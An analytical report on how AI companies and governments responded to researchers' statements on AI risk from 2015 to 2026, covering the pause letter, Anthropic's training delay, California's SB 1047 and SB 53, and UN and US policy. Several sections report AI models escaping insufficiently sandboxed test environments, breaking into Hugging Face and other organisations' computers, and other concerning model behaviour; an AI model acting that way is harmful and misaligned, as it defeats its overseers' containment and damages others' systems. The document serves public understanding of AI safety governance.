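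Congress did not enact the tax. Two months before the statement, voters in Washington State had rejected a carbon fee after opponents, mainly oil companies, spent about $31 million campaigning against it. Some oil companies publicly backed the plan behind the economists' statement, but in 2021 Greenpeace secretly recorded an ExxonMobil lobbyist saying that a carbon tax was never going to happen and that it gave the company a useful talking point. ExxonMobil's chief executive disowned the remarks.

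Voters' attitudes are part of the explanation, along with company money. Many voters dislike any tax they can see at the petrol pump and may not trust a government to send the money back. The economists could show that most households would gain from the rebates, but no organisation representing those households depended on the rebates. When Congress passed a major climate law in 2022, it paid companies to produce clean energy and left out a general carbon tax. Manufacturers and power companies that stood to receive the money had good reason to lobby for the law.

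## What AI companies did after the statements

The carbon tax that economists called for required an act of Congress, but an AI company can pause a training run whenever its managers choose. The companies' conduct is therefore a fairly direct test of any statement that asks them to act. The table sorts the main cases by what happened after each statement, though the signatories did not always cause it.

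| Statement | Response | What companies did next |
|---|---|---|
| Google employees' letter on Project Maven, 2018 | Followed by a change | Google gave up a military contract and ruled out AI weapons until 2025 |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Ignored, or answered in words | Companies kept training and releasing models |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Answered in words, then partly followed by change | Company heads signed it, published safety policies and greatly increased spending on AI |
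| "Right to Warn" letter, June 2024 | Mostly answered in words | OpenAI had already dropped the contract terms at issue |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Answered in words | Company leaders signed it or agreed with it |
| Individual warnings, September 2026 | Answered in words, then followed by a small change | Anthropic let outside evaluators in |
| *The MisAnthropic Statement*, November 2026 | Main demand ignored | Anthropic kept automating its research but announced that it had delayed a training run |

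### The warnings of 2023

These are some of the models and ventures that appeared in the six months after the pause letter.

| Date in 2023 | Company | Release or venture |
|---|---|---|
| 19 April | Stability AI, whose chief executive had signed | StableLM language models |
| 10 May | Google | PaLM 2, and news that a larger model, Gemini, was in training |
| 11 July | Anthropic | Claude 2 |
| 12 July | xAI, whose founder, Elon Musk, had signed | Public launch of the company |
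| 18 July | Meta | Llama 2 |
| 25 September | Amazon and Anthropic | Investment of up to $4 billion in Anthropic |

None of the models released in those months clearly surpassed GPT-4, the letter's limit, so some companies may have complied without intending to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators in May that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. But he had complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and there is no sign that the letter changed OpenAI's plans. Google did not comply, and in December it reported that the largest version of Gemini beat GPT-4 on most tests.

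One signatory's company released StableLM, which didn't contradict the letter because the model was far smaller than GPT-4. Musk, who also signed, had registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March, before the letter came out, and spent the proposed pause assembling a team to compete with OpenAI.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the letter had not persuaded him because slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He gave this explanation three years later, but it fits what Anthropic was doing at the time. About a week after the letter, journalists reported on a leaked pitch in which Anthropic promised investors a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching", which the Future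 of Life Institute now cites against the company.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement in May 2023, and their companies made safety commitments afterwards. In July OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would work on controlling superintelligence. In September Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause training if its safeguards became inadequate for the risks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies of their own by May 2024. Governments were also asking for such policies, so the companies might have adopted them even if their heads had not signed the statement.

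The two most specific promises did not last. OpenAI dissolved its team within a year, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. In February 2026 Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *Anthropic研究员辞职，警告AI竞赛正“拿全人类的命下注”* (2026), the company would now delay development only if it was ahead of its rivals and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

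Spending on AI grew rapidly after the extinction statement, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Google's parent company raised its capital spending from about $32 billion in 2023 to about $91 billion in 2025, largely to build and equip data centres. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a plan to invest $500 billion over four years. The companies don't publish comparable totals for safety research, so outsiders can't tell whether its share of their budgets rose or fell.

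### Employees with leverage

Employees have more leverage than outsiders because they can threaten to stop working. In April 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter to their chief executive about Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war", and asked it to cancel its contract and promise never to build warfare technology. About a dozen employees resigned over the project.

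On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract when it ran out in 2019. According to press reports of the meeting, she said Google would not choose to pursue Maven again because the backlash had been terrible for the company. A week later Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The order of events fits the claim that employees caused the change, and her reported explanation is strong evidence for it.

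The employees had several advantages. They were addressing their own employer, their skills were scarce, and the contract was worth a tiny fraction of Google's revenue. They also wanted something Google could do whatever its competitors did. But other contractors took over the work, so the campaign affected Google more than the Pentagon.

In February 2025 Google removed the passage about weapons from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and a colleague wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Hassabis had signed the 2018 pledge never to let machines decide to kill. The new principles don't necessarily break that pledge, because a company can build military AI that leaves the decision to a person. But the change shows that a company can withdraw a voluntary rule once its managers see the market differently and staff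 have less power to object.

OpenAI's staff used their leverage even more effectively in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. The threat was credible because nearly everyone made it together and Microsoft had offered to hire them. The employees weren't asking for more caution, though, and the same threat might be harder to organise in support of a slowdown that could reduce the value of their shares.

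The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 had only 13 signatories, all current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous. They asked AI companies to let staff criticise them over risks, set up anonymous channels for raising concerns, and not punish people who went public after those channels had failed. One complaint was about non-disparagement terms, in which departing employees promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI had threatened to take back shares former staff had already earned if they refused to sign.

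The letter came out on 4 June, too late to be credited with ending this practice. Press coverage and one signatory's refusal to accept OpenAI's terms had more effect than the letter. The signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign the company's agreement when he left, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. The news site Vox exposed OpenAI's terms on 17 May, Altman apologised the next day, and the company began releasing former staff from the terms later that month. Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, and one of its founders later said that the company had started removing them on 1 June.

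### From July to September 2026

Many AI company leaders signed *Pacing the Frontier*, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The day after its release, Altman told reporters that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest". He also said that OpenAI had helped to shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The statement addressed its request to the US government, so a company could agree without changing anything.

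OpenAI did slow down that summer, but Altman said this was because its own models had broken into Hugging Face, which forced the company to pause training. The pause can't have stopped most research for long. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025.

On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model so far. Three days later its chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Constantin (2026) points out in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that OpenAI reported on the same day that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work.

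Jakub Pachocki also explained why OpenAI was still training smarter models. He said the strongest reason was that people will need powerful AI to defend themselves against other AI, but he warned against using this as an excuse for recklessness (quoted in Willison, 2026). The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, understood him to mean that OpenAI would hold back further scaling when necessary but could not make the world safe by itself. The company didn't say what would make it hold back.

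On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said that executives expressed fear in private but toned it down for the press. He was leaving the industry, which made his warning much stronger evidence of sincere concern than a signature that his employer had approved.

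Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed the next day. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The two men agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether to keep working at Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, also warned of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

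Amodei published his call for restraint on 12 September. He wanted democratic countries and their companies to agree on limits to the pace of AI progress, and then to seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. The only step Anthropic committed to take on its own was to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check whether the company kept its safety promises and report incidents. They had started work by November. The evaluators' access wouldn't slow training, but rivals are more likely to trust a promise to slow down if outsiders can see whether the company keeps it.

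Martin reports in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within a day. Altman also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares to the public. None of the three companies is known to have stopped a training run because of the essay.

By November Christiano had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and was asking for more than Amodei had. He argued that companies should stop improving their algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft, saying, "I think they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He was speaking as a private citizen, so his words didn't commit OpenAI to anything.

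### Anthropic's delay

On 18 November, as Anthropic was going public, the Future of Life Institute publicised *The MisAnthropic Statement* with its own charges. It said that Anthropic had abandoned its promise to pause unsafe development, and that Claude, Anthropic's AI, now wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, demanded that Anthropic immediately stop pursuing recursive self-improvement and push for laws requiring its competitors to stop too.

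Twelve days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

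This is hard to attribute to the institute's campaign. Amodei wrote that the company had decided "recently" and that the delay began in November, so managers may have made the decision before the 18th. The measures are also closer to his own September proposals than to Aguirre's demand. A dated internal record of the decision would help settle the question.

Anthropic's six-week delay of one large training run probably gained very little time. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate comes from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown and thinks the figure is slightly too low. Anthropic continued the rest of its research, so its researchers can keep looking for better methods with existing models and use them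 in the postponed run.

| Measure | Estimated delay to full automation of AI research | Estimated delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new frontier model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for a law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures, also from the AI Futures Project, are medians of very wide ranges and assume that the waits continue throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They explain that researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind. Amodei had hoped that pacing might add a year or two.

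He called the six-week delay "very substantial", and it may be for Anthropic's competitive position. Leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could use up half of a three-month lead. Customers may switch to a rival that releases its new model first, even if Anthropic's research has barely slowed. The delay could therefore hurt the company a lot while making the world only slightly safer.

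A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that the pause might not have been much of a sacrifice for Anthropic, which may have just finished pretraining one generation of models and planned to spend the next weeks refining them anyway. Another commenter replied that someone would blow the whistle if the pause were fake. The outside evaluators could help by checking whether an earlier schedule had really put the training run in November.

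### What else could explain the companies' conduct

Amodei said that two things had changed his mind by September. One was the attack on Hugging Face, and the other was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He could see this in Anthropic's own work, so he didn't have to learn it from the employees' statement. His essay uses the phrase "pacing the frontier" and links to the employees' website, so the statement seems to have influenced his wording. But he had signed it himself, and in June, before the employees did so, Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause.

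The evidence best supports security incidents as a cause. Altman and Amodei both cited the Hugging Face attack, and Coxon thought it had made agreements between American companies more viable. OpenAI disclosed six more cases of concerning or unexpected behaviour by its models in September (PBS News, *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns*, 2026). Incidents explain the November delay less well, since Amodei said no incident or credible suspicion of one had led to it. The attack could still have persuaded Anthropic to raise its standards in general.

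Expected regulation might explain the timing. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions were growing. Amodei outlined a federal law and presented the delay and the 14-day wait as first steps towards following it. A company that already obeys a mild version of a rule is well placed to influence the final one. The measures could still be sincere, because a manager who wanted the law for safety reasons would also want to show that it could work.

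Anthropic also had a reputation to protect with both investors and critics. Its shares had fallen below their initial price the week before the announcement and rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) relays in *AI*. Investors may have liked the announcement or concluded that six weeks would cost little. AI shares had fallen in September after the leaders of several companies called for a general slowdown.

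The employees' statement may also have made it easier for chief executives to call for restraint, because they knew that many senior people, including rivals' chief scientists, had already said something similar by signing it. That could help explain why Altman and others agreed with Amodei so quickly, but no known document confirms it.

### The race argument

A company may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that someone at Anthropic might put the chance of a good outcome at about 80 per cent if Anthropic quickly builds superintelligence, and 60 per cent if a rival does. If Anthropic has an even chance of building it first, staying in the race gives a 70 per cent chance of a good outcome, compared with 60 per cent if it quits. If a slowdown by everyone would give 90 per cent, Anthropic should campaign for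 one and keep building until it happens.

The conclusion changes if Anthropic's presence makes everyone hurry. If the extra competition lowers both figures by ten percentage points, staying in the race gives 60 per cent, the same as quitting. If it lowers them by more, Anthropic should quit. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", so he and his critics disagree mainly about how large this effect is and how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals.

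Axios and Martin both describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game each player does better by racing even if the other has slowed down, so a promise isn't enough and someone has to punish cheating. But companies that mean what they say may instead be in what game theorists call an assurance game, where each would rather slow down if it could be sure that the others were doing so. Inspectors might then be enough, because a company that saw its rivals slowing down would not want to cheat. A company that cares mostly about taking its rivals' customers would still be in a prisoner's dilemma, and would need the threat of a penalty to slow down.

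China makes agreement harder. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, which allows a delay of weeks but not of several years. Lifland and his colleagues think making superintelligence safe would take a slowdown of many years, so they consider an international deal necessary. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed.

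Chinese commentators have their own version of the race argument. *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), a commentary republished by Huxiu, urges readers not to be frightened by Silicon Valley's calls to slow AI. It argues that a country that is behind and slows down will never catch up, and that international standards would turn the leaders' position into law. It also finds a contradiction in Pachocki's essay, arguing that if a company says that it must be the fastest and that everyone should slow down, only the first is likely to happen.

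### Warning while building

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends Anthropic by arguing that it can make the whole industry safer by taking part, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He still considers stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and people would lose its benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

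Coxon accepted that Anthropic understood the danger but called its strategy a "hubristic gamble" that a private company had no right to take for everyone. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic draws rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He believes even the best current practices are far from adequate, which would make this a bad trade. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares the companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He thinks the driver should stop, and likens Amodei's offer to slowing to 85.

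The critics make different accusations. Häggström's complaint would stand even if Amodei were sincere, while Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, accuses Anthropic's executives of wearing "two faces". Coxon, one of Anthropic's harshest critics, rejects the idea that its people warn of extinction as a marketing stunt. The warnings also led to demands for regulation and a fall in AI shares, which counts against a marketing motive.

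The companies' lobbying is a better place to look for hypocrisy. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, as saying that technology companies often pay lobbyists to oppose what the companies say in public. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic would not support a California safety bill until legislators had removed key provisions. Amodei now says he wants a federal law that requires testing and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, though his own company has so far cut that wait to 14 days. If Congress takes up such a bill, Anthropic's lobbyists will have to defend the longer wait or argue for a shorter one.

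## What governments and legislatures did after the statements

Officials have responded to AI researchers through speeches, votes and vetoes, so their reasoning is often easier to trace than a company's. The most direct sign that a statement reached officials is that they quoted it. But they also quote experts who support what they already planned to do, so the order of events matters too.

### Autonomous weapons

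In July 2015, Russell and Walsh announced a letter from AI researchers calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Such weapons would select and attack targets without a person making the decision. The signatories expected them to be cheap to produce and feared that terrorists and dictators would soon acquire them.

Governments were already discussing the subject before the letter. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, had held expert meetings on it in May 2014 and April 2015, and Russell had spoken at the second. In December 2016 the treaty's members set up a formal group of governmental experts. The letter may have contributed to that decision, but human rights organisations had been campaigning for a ban since 2013.

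The best evidence of a link comes from the European Parliament. In September 2018 it voted 566 to 47 for a resolution urging governments to negotiate a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The preamble lists the 2015 letter, the 2017 appeal by company founders and the 2018 pledge among the documents members took into account. In 2021 the European Union adopted a binding rule that bars its new defence fund from paying for lethal autonomous weapons that attack people without "meaningful human control", a phrase that also appears in the 2015 letter.

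But the Parliament had already called for a ban in February 2014, seventeen months before the letter, and the phrase "meaningful human control" came from Article 36, a British campaign group. The researchers gave members of the Parliament a stronger case for a position they already held.

Britain still refused to support a ban after the letter. Its Foreign Office had said a few months earlier that it saw no need for one because the existing laws of war were sufficient. The United Nations talks have moved slowly, partly because the expert group works by consensus and a single country can block a decision. In 2019 its members agreed on eleven nonbinding principles.

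Frustrated governments took the matter to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In July 2023 the secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, and that December the Assembly voted 152 to 4 to collect governments' views on the weapons. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee supported further work by 156 votes to 5, but the United States and Russia, two of the countries best able to build the weapons, voted against it. There was still no ban at the start of 2026.

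### Britain, Europe and Washington in 2023

On 29 March 2023, the day the Future of Life Institute presented the pause letter to journalists, the British government published a plan for AI that included no new regulator and no immediate legislation. Seven months later, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak read out the 22-word extinction statement in a speech about AI risk. He used it to explain why he was setting up an AI Safety Institute to test new models.

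The order of events makes it harder to say what changed Sunak's mind. On 24 May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the official account of the meeting mentioned "existential threats". The Center for AI Safety published its statement six days later. All three men signed it, so Sunak may have heard the warning from them before it was published. Within days of the statement he assured the public that the government was looking at the subject carefully, and in June he announced an international summit.

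Sunak's speech is strong evidence that the statement helped him justify the new institute, but the statement did not persuade him to regulate. In the same speech he said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate" and told listeners that extinction was not something to lose sleep over.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union issued a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. They also supported a scientific review of the evidence, which became the International AI Safety Report, but they accepted no binding limits. Before the next summit, in May 2024, a group of prominent researchers complained that world leaders were still not acting. Russell said in a University of Oxford press release (2024) that there were "more regulations on sandwich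 shops" than on AI companies.

The European Union was already writing its AI Act when the pause letter appeared. The European Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, and member governments had added provisions on general-purpose AI in December 2022. On 17 April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the Act replied to the pause letter with their own letter. They disagreed with its more alarmist passages but accepted its core message that powerful AI needed political attention. They promised rules for the models behind products such as ChatGPT and asked the American and European presidents to call a summit.

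In June the Parliament adopted a version of the Act with those rules. The final law requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. The twelve members' letter shows that the people drafting the law knew about the pause letter, though none of the twelve supported the six-month pause. They also knew about ChatGPT, and they had begun work on such rules before the pause letter came out, so the pause letter can at most have strengthened the rules or sped them up.

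Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the Commission, also quoted the extinction statement in her annual address that September. She proposed an international panel of experts on AI, similar to the one on climate. The Commission had already proposed the Act more than two years earlier, so the statement helped her argue for the panel more than for the Act.

American senators discussed the pause letter at a hearing on 16 May 2023, where the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had signed it, testified. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, rejected a moratorium because the rest of the world would not pause. In October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of very large models to report their safety tests to the government and also covered owners of large computing clusters. The pause letter had proposed that governments track capable systems and computing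 power.

The order doesn't mention either of the 2023 statements. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had met many experts and had seen fake images of himself. Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI, and Reed said it gave the president plenty more to worry about. Some of the experts Biden met may have passed on the signatories' proposals, but the public record shows only that the order came after the statements.

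On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. He could do this alone because Congress had never written the order into law. Its reporting requirements for companies ended, although the arguments for them had not changed since 2023.

### Two bills in California

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill that would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued them if their negligence led to a disaster. Experts wrote to the legislature and Governor Gavin Newsom, some supporting the bill and others opposing it.

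| Date in 2024 | Writers | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August | Fei-Fei Li, Stanford computer scientist | Against: it would harm open models and academic research |
| 7 August | Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Lawrence Lessig, a law professor | For: it was the least that effective regulation required |
| 15 August | Eight of California's Democrats in Congress | Against: the science of testing was too immature |
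| 21 August | OpenAI | Against: the federal government should regulate instead |
| 21 August | Anthropic | Benefits probably outweighed the costs after amendments |
| 9 September | More than 100 current and former AI company employees | For: the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks |

California's legislature passed SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He said it regulated models by their size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and could give the public a false sense of security. He did not reject regulation in principle or dismiss the warnings of catastrophe.

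Newsom didn't credit any of the letters with his decision, but on the day of the veto he announced that Li, who had argued publicly against the bill, and two other academics would advise the state on how to regulate AI. Li had an interest in the outcome, because a venture capital firm that opposed the bill had invested in her start-up. The veto went against Bengio and Hinton, both Turing Award winners, who had supported the bill. Newsom was also under pressure from technology companies and members of his own party to veto it.

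The working group that Li helped to lead published its report in June 2025. It recommended that companies publish more about their safety practices and report dangerous incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. It also favoured outside evaluation. By then Wiener had introduced a modest new bill, SB 53, which protected whistleblowers. In July he added requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents, and said he was following the group's recommendations.

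Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and his office said the law built on the report. The law applies its strictest duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation. It does not require developers to be able to shut a model down or to undergo outside audits.

This is the clearest case of experts influencing an AI law, because the bill changed after the report and both politicians named the report as a reason. The governor who would decide on the bill had commissioned the experts, and they had months to study and revise proposals. People who wrote letters could only hope he would read a page or two during a lobbying campaign. Still, the working group might not have existed without SB 1047, and the researchers who supported that bill helped it reach Newsom's desk. They may have contributed to the narrower law even though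 Newsom vetoed the bill they wanted.

### Red lines at the United Nations

In September 2025 the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa presented the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. The signatories wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which uses of AI and which AI behaviors to prohibit. Under their proposal, as described in eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, countries would draft the red lines, scientists would publish standards for verifying them, and international forums would endorse the result. A binding treaty would follow.

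Two days after Ressa's speech, the Security Council held a debate on AI, with Bengio among the invited experts. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. He was speaking about global governance in general and did not name the campaign. But verifiable red lines would need some international authority, or at least an agreement that Washington accepted, so his speech ruled out much of what the signatories had asked for.

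The United Nations has since set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments. Neither resulted from the campaign, which went public a month after the General Assembly approved both in August 2025. The panel reviews evidence and has no power to prohibit anything. In October 2026, less than three months before the campaigners' deadline, scientists were still asking governments to create an international body that could set standards.

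### Washington in 2026

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 addressed their request to the US government. Neither Nolan nor ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), both published the day after the release, quotes a response from a government official. OpenAI replied that it hoped to contribute to government-led work.

Officials were hearing from others at the same time. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Nvidia and other large technology companies had urged policymakers four days earlier not to ban open-source models, and a group of economists had called for stronger regulation a few days before that. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a body to set standards for new models, which Sam Altman, Elon Musk and the head of Microsoft supported. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*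 covers the letter on open models and the letter on pacing together. Someone could sign both, but publishing a model's weights makes it harder to slow AI down because nobody can recall them afterwards. Officials who preferred not to act could truthfully say that the industry had not agreed on what it wanted.

The administration had already held back models without being asked, before the employees' statement. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. These restrictions applied to the release of finished models, while the employees were worried about how fast companies develop new ones.

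Trump's best-known refusal came in September, in response to Amodei's essay and other company heads' support for it. In Ireland on 13 September, he called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" that he didn't identify, NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports. He said "Whoever wins AI, wins," but allowed that "we can put guardrails". The next day he was more dismissive, saying all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*.

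Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, also opposed a moratorium because he thought it would let China overtake the United States. He wanted the companies to take the lead in making AI safer. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. He wrote that they should stop pretending to need permission, and suggested that they were worried about being sued if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

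*Pacing the Frontier* said that no company could safely slow down alone, and Sacks replied that each was free to do so. His point is fair if a company claims that the law forces it to continue, but it doesn't address the competitive pressure described by the employees who signed it.

Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes the president's position to his view of AI as a contest with China. She describes Congress as divided and inactive, and thinks major safety legislation is unlikely before a serious incident. If she is right, more signatures from researchers wouldn't have helped much, because Trump's objection doesn't depend on how many of them are worried.

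In the following weeks, however, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures that had no formal means of enforcement. On 4 October, after a meeting with company heads the week before, Trump announced what he called a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. His stated aim was to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026).

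The task force has four leaders and no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission as its heads. The task force had formally adopted its charter by 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Its members have 120 days to finish, so their recommendations should reach Trump in about February 2027.

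*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes a cabinet that disagrees about regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles have quietly encouraged some oversight, including voluntary government reviews of new models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have put models through these reviews. Sacks and Emil Michael of the Pentagon are wary of anything that could slow development or reduce competition.

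Scott Kupor, one of the four leaders, told Curi that fixed rules could quickly become obsolete. He and other officials think outside audits and reports to company boards can achieve much of what regulation would, because directors who ignore them risk liability under securities law. Kupor also said the government had to show it takes people's "anxieties" seriously. He seemed to be responding more to worried voters than to researchers who had signed statements, and he named no expert statement as a reason for the task force.

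The task force came ten weeks after the employees' statement and three weeks after the company heads' appeals. It also came after several attacks by escaped AI models. Trump has refused a slowdown outright, but his administration has moved a little towards oversight. Nothing on the public record shows that any statement caused this move. If Bessent or Wiles used the signatures to argue with Sacks, their notes or memoirs might one day show it.

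### The October letter

About 400 scientists began their letter of 13 October 2026 on AI models capable of cyberattacks with incidents that several organisations had disclosed. The organisations' models had "bypassed insufficiently sandboxed environments", meaning test systems supposed to contain them, and had broken into other organisations' computers. The scientists warned that such incidents would continue and that future ones would be "far more damaging to our exposed critical infrastructure", according to The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026).

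In their letter, the scientists asked for isolated testing, international containment standards, a register of incidents, independent oversight, and more research on safety and containment. They wanted developers to adopt strict containment at once, without waiting for governments. In *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026), David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said the scientists had drafted the letter after talking to people in both AI and computer security.

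The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Newspapers reported her remark alongside the letter, but she made it on the Friday before the letter came out (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). She was giving her general view and may not have seen the scientists' proposals, though her remark suggests she would resist them. The scientists could answer that the Act covers companies that do business in Europe, whereas a model that escapes from a laboratory in California or Beijing can attack a European hospital even if its developer sells nothing there.

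Reuters reports that on 11 October the Trump administration lifted a block that had stopped American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models. This was a step towards the independent testing that the scientists wanted, but they published two days later, so it also cannot be counted as a success for them.

Canada's government was the most receptive, and it too had acted before the letter. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already suggested an international "technology stability board" to oversee testing and the release of models, with a system for reporting incidents. Nichols observes that the scientists' solution may already be in development. But some signatories had access to the government before they signed. Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis lead research at the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and Gillian Hadfield had recently joined the prime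 minister's council on AI. Solomon may have got the idea from people like them, in which case the experts influenced him as advisers before the letter.

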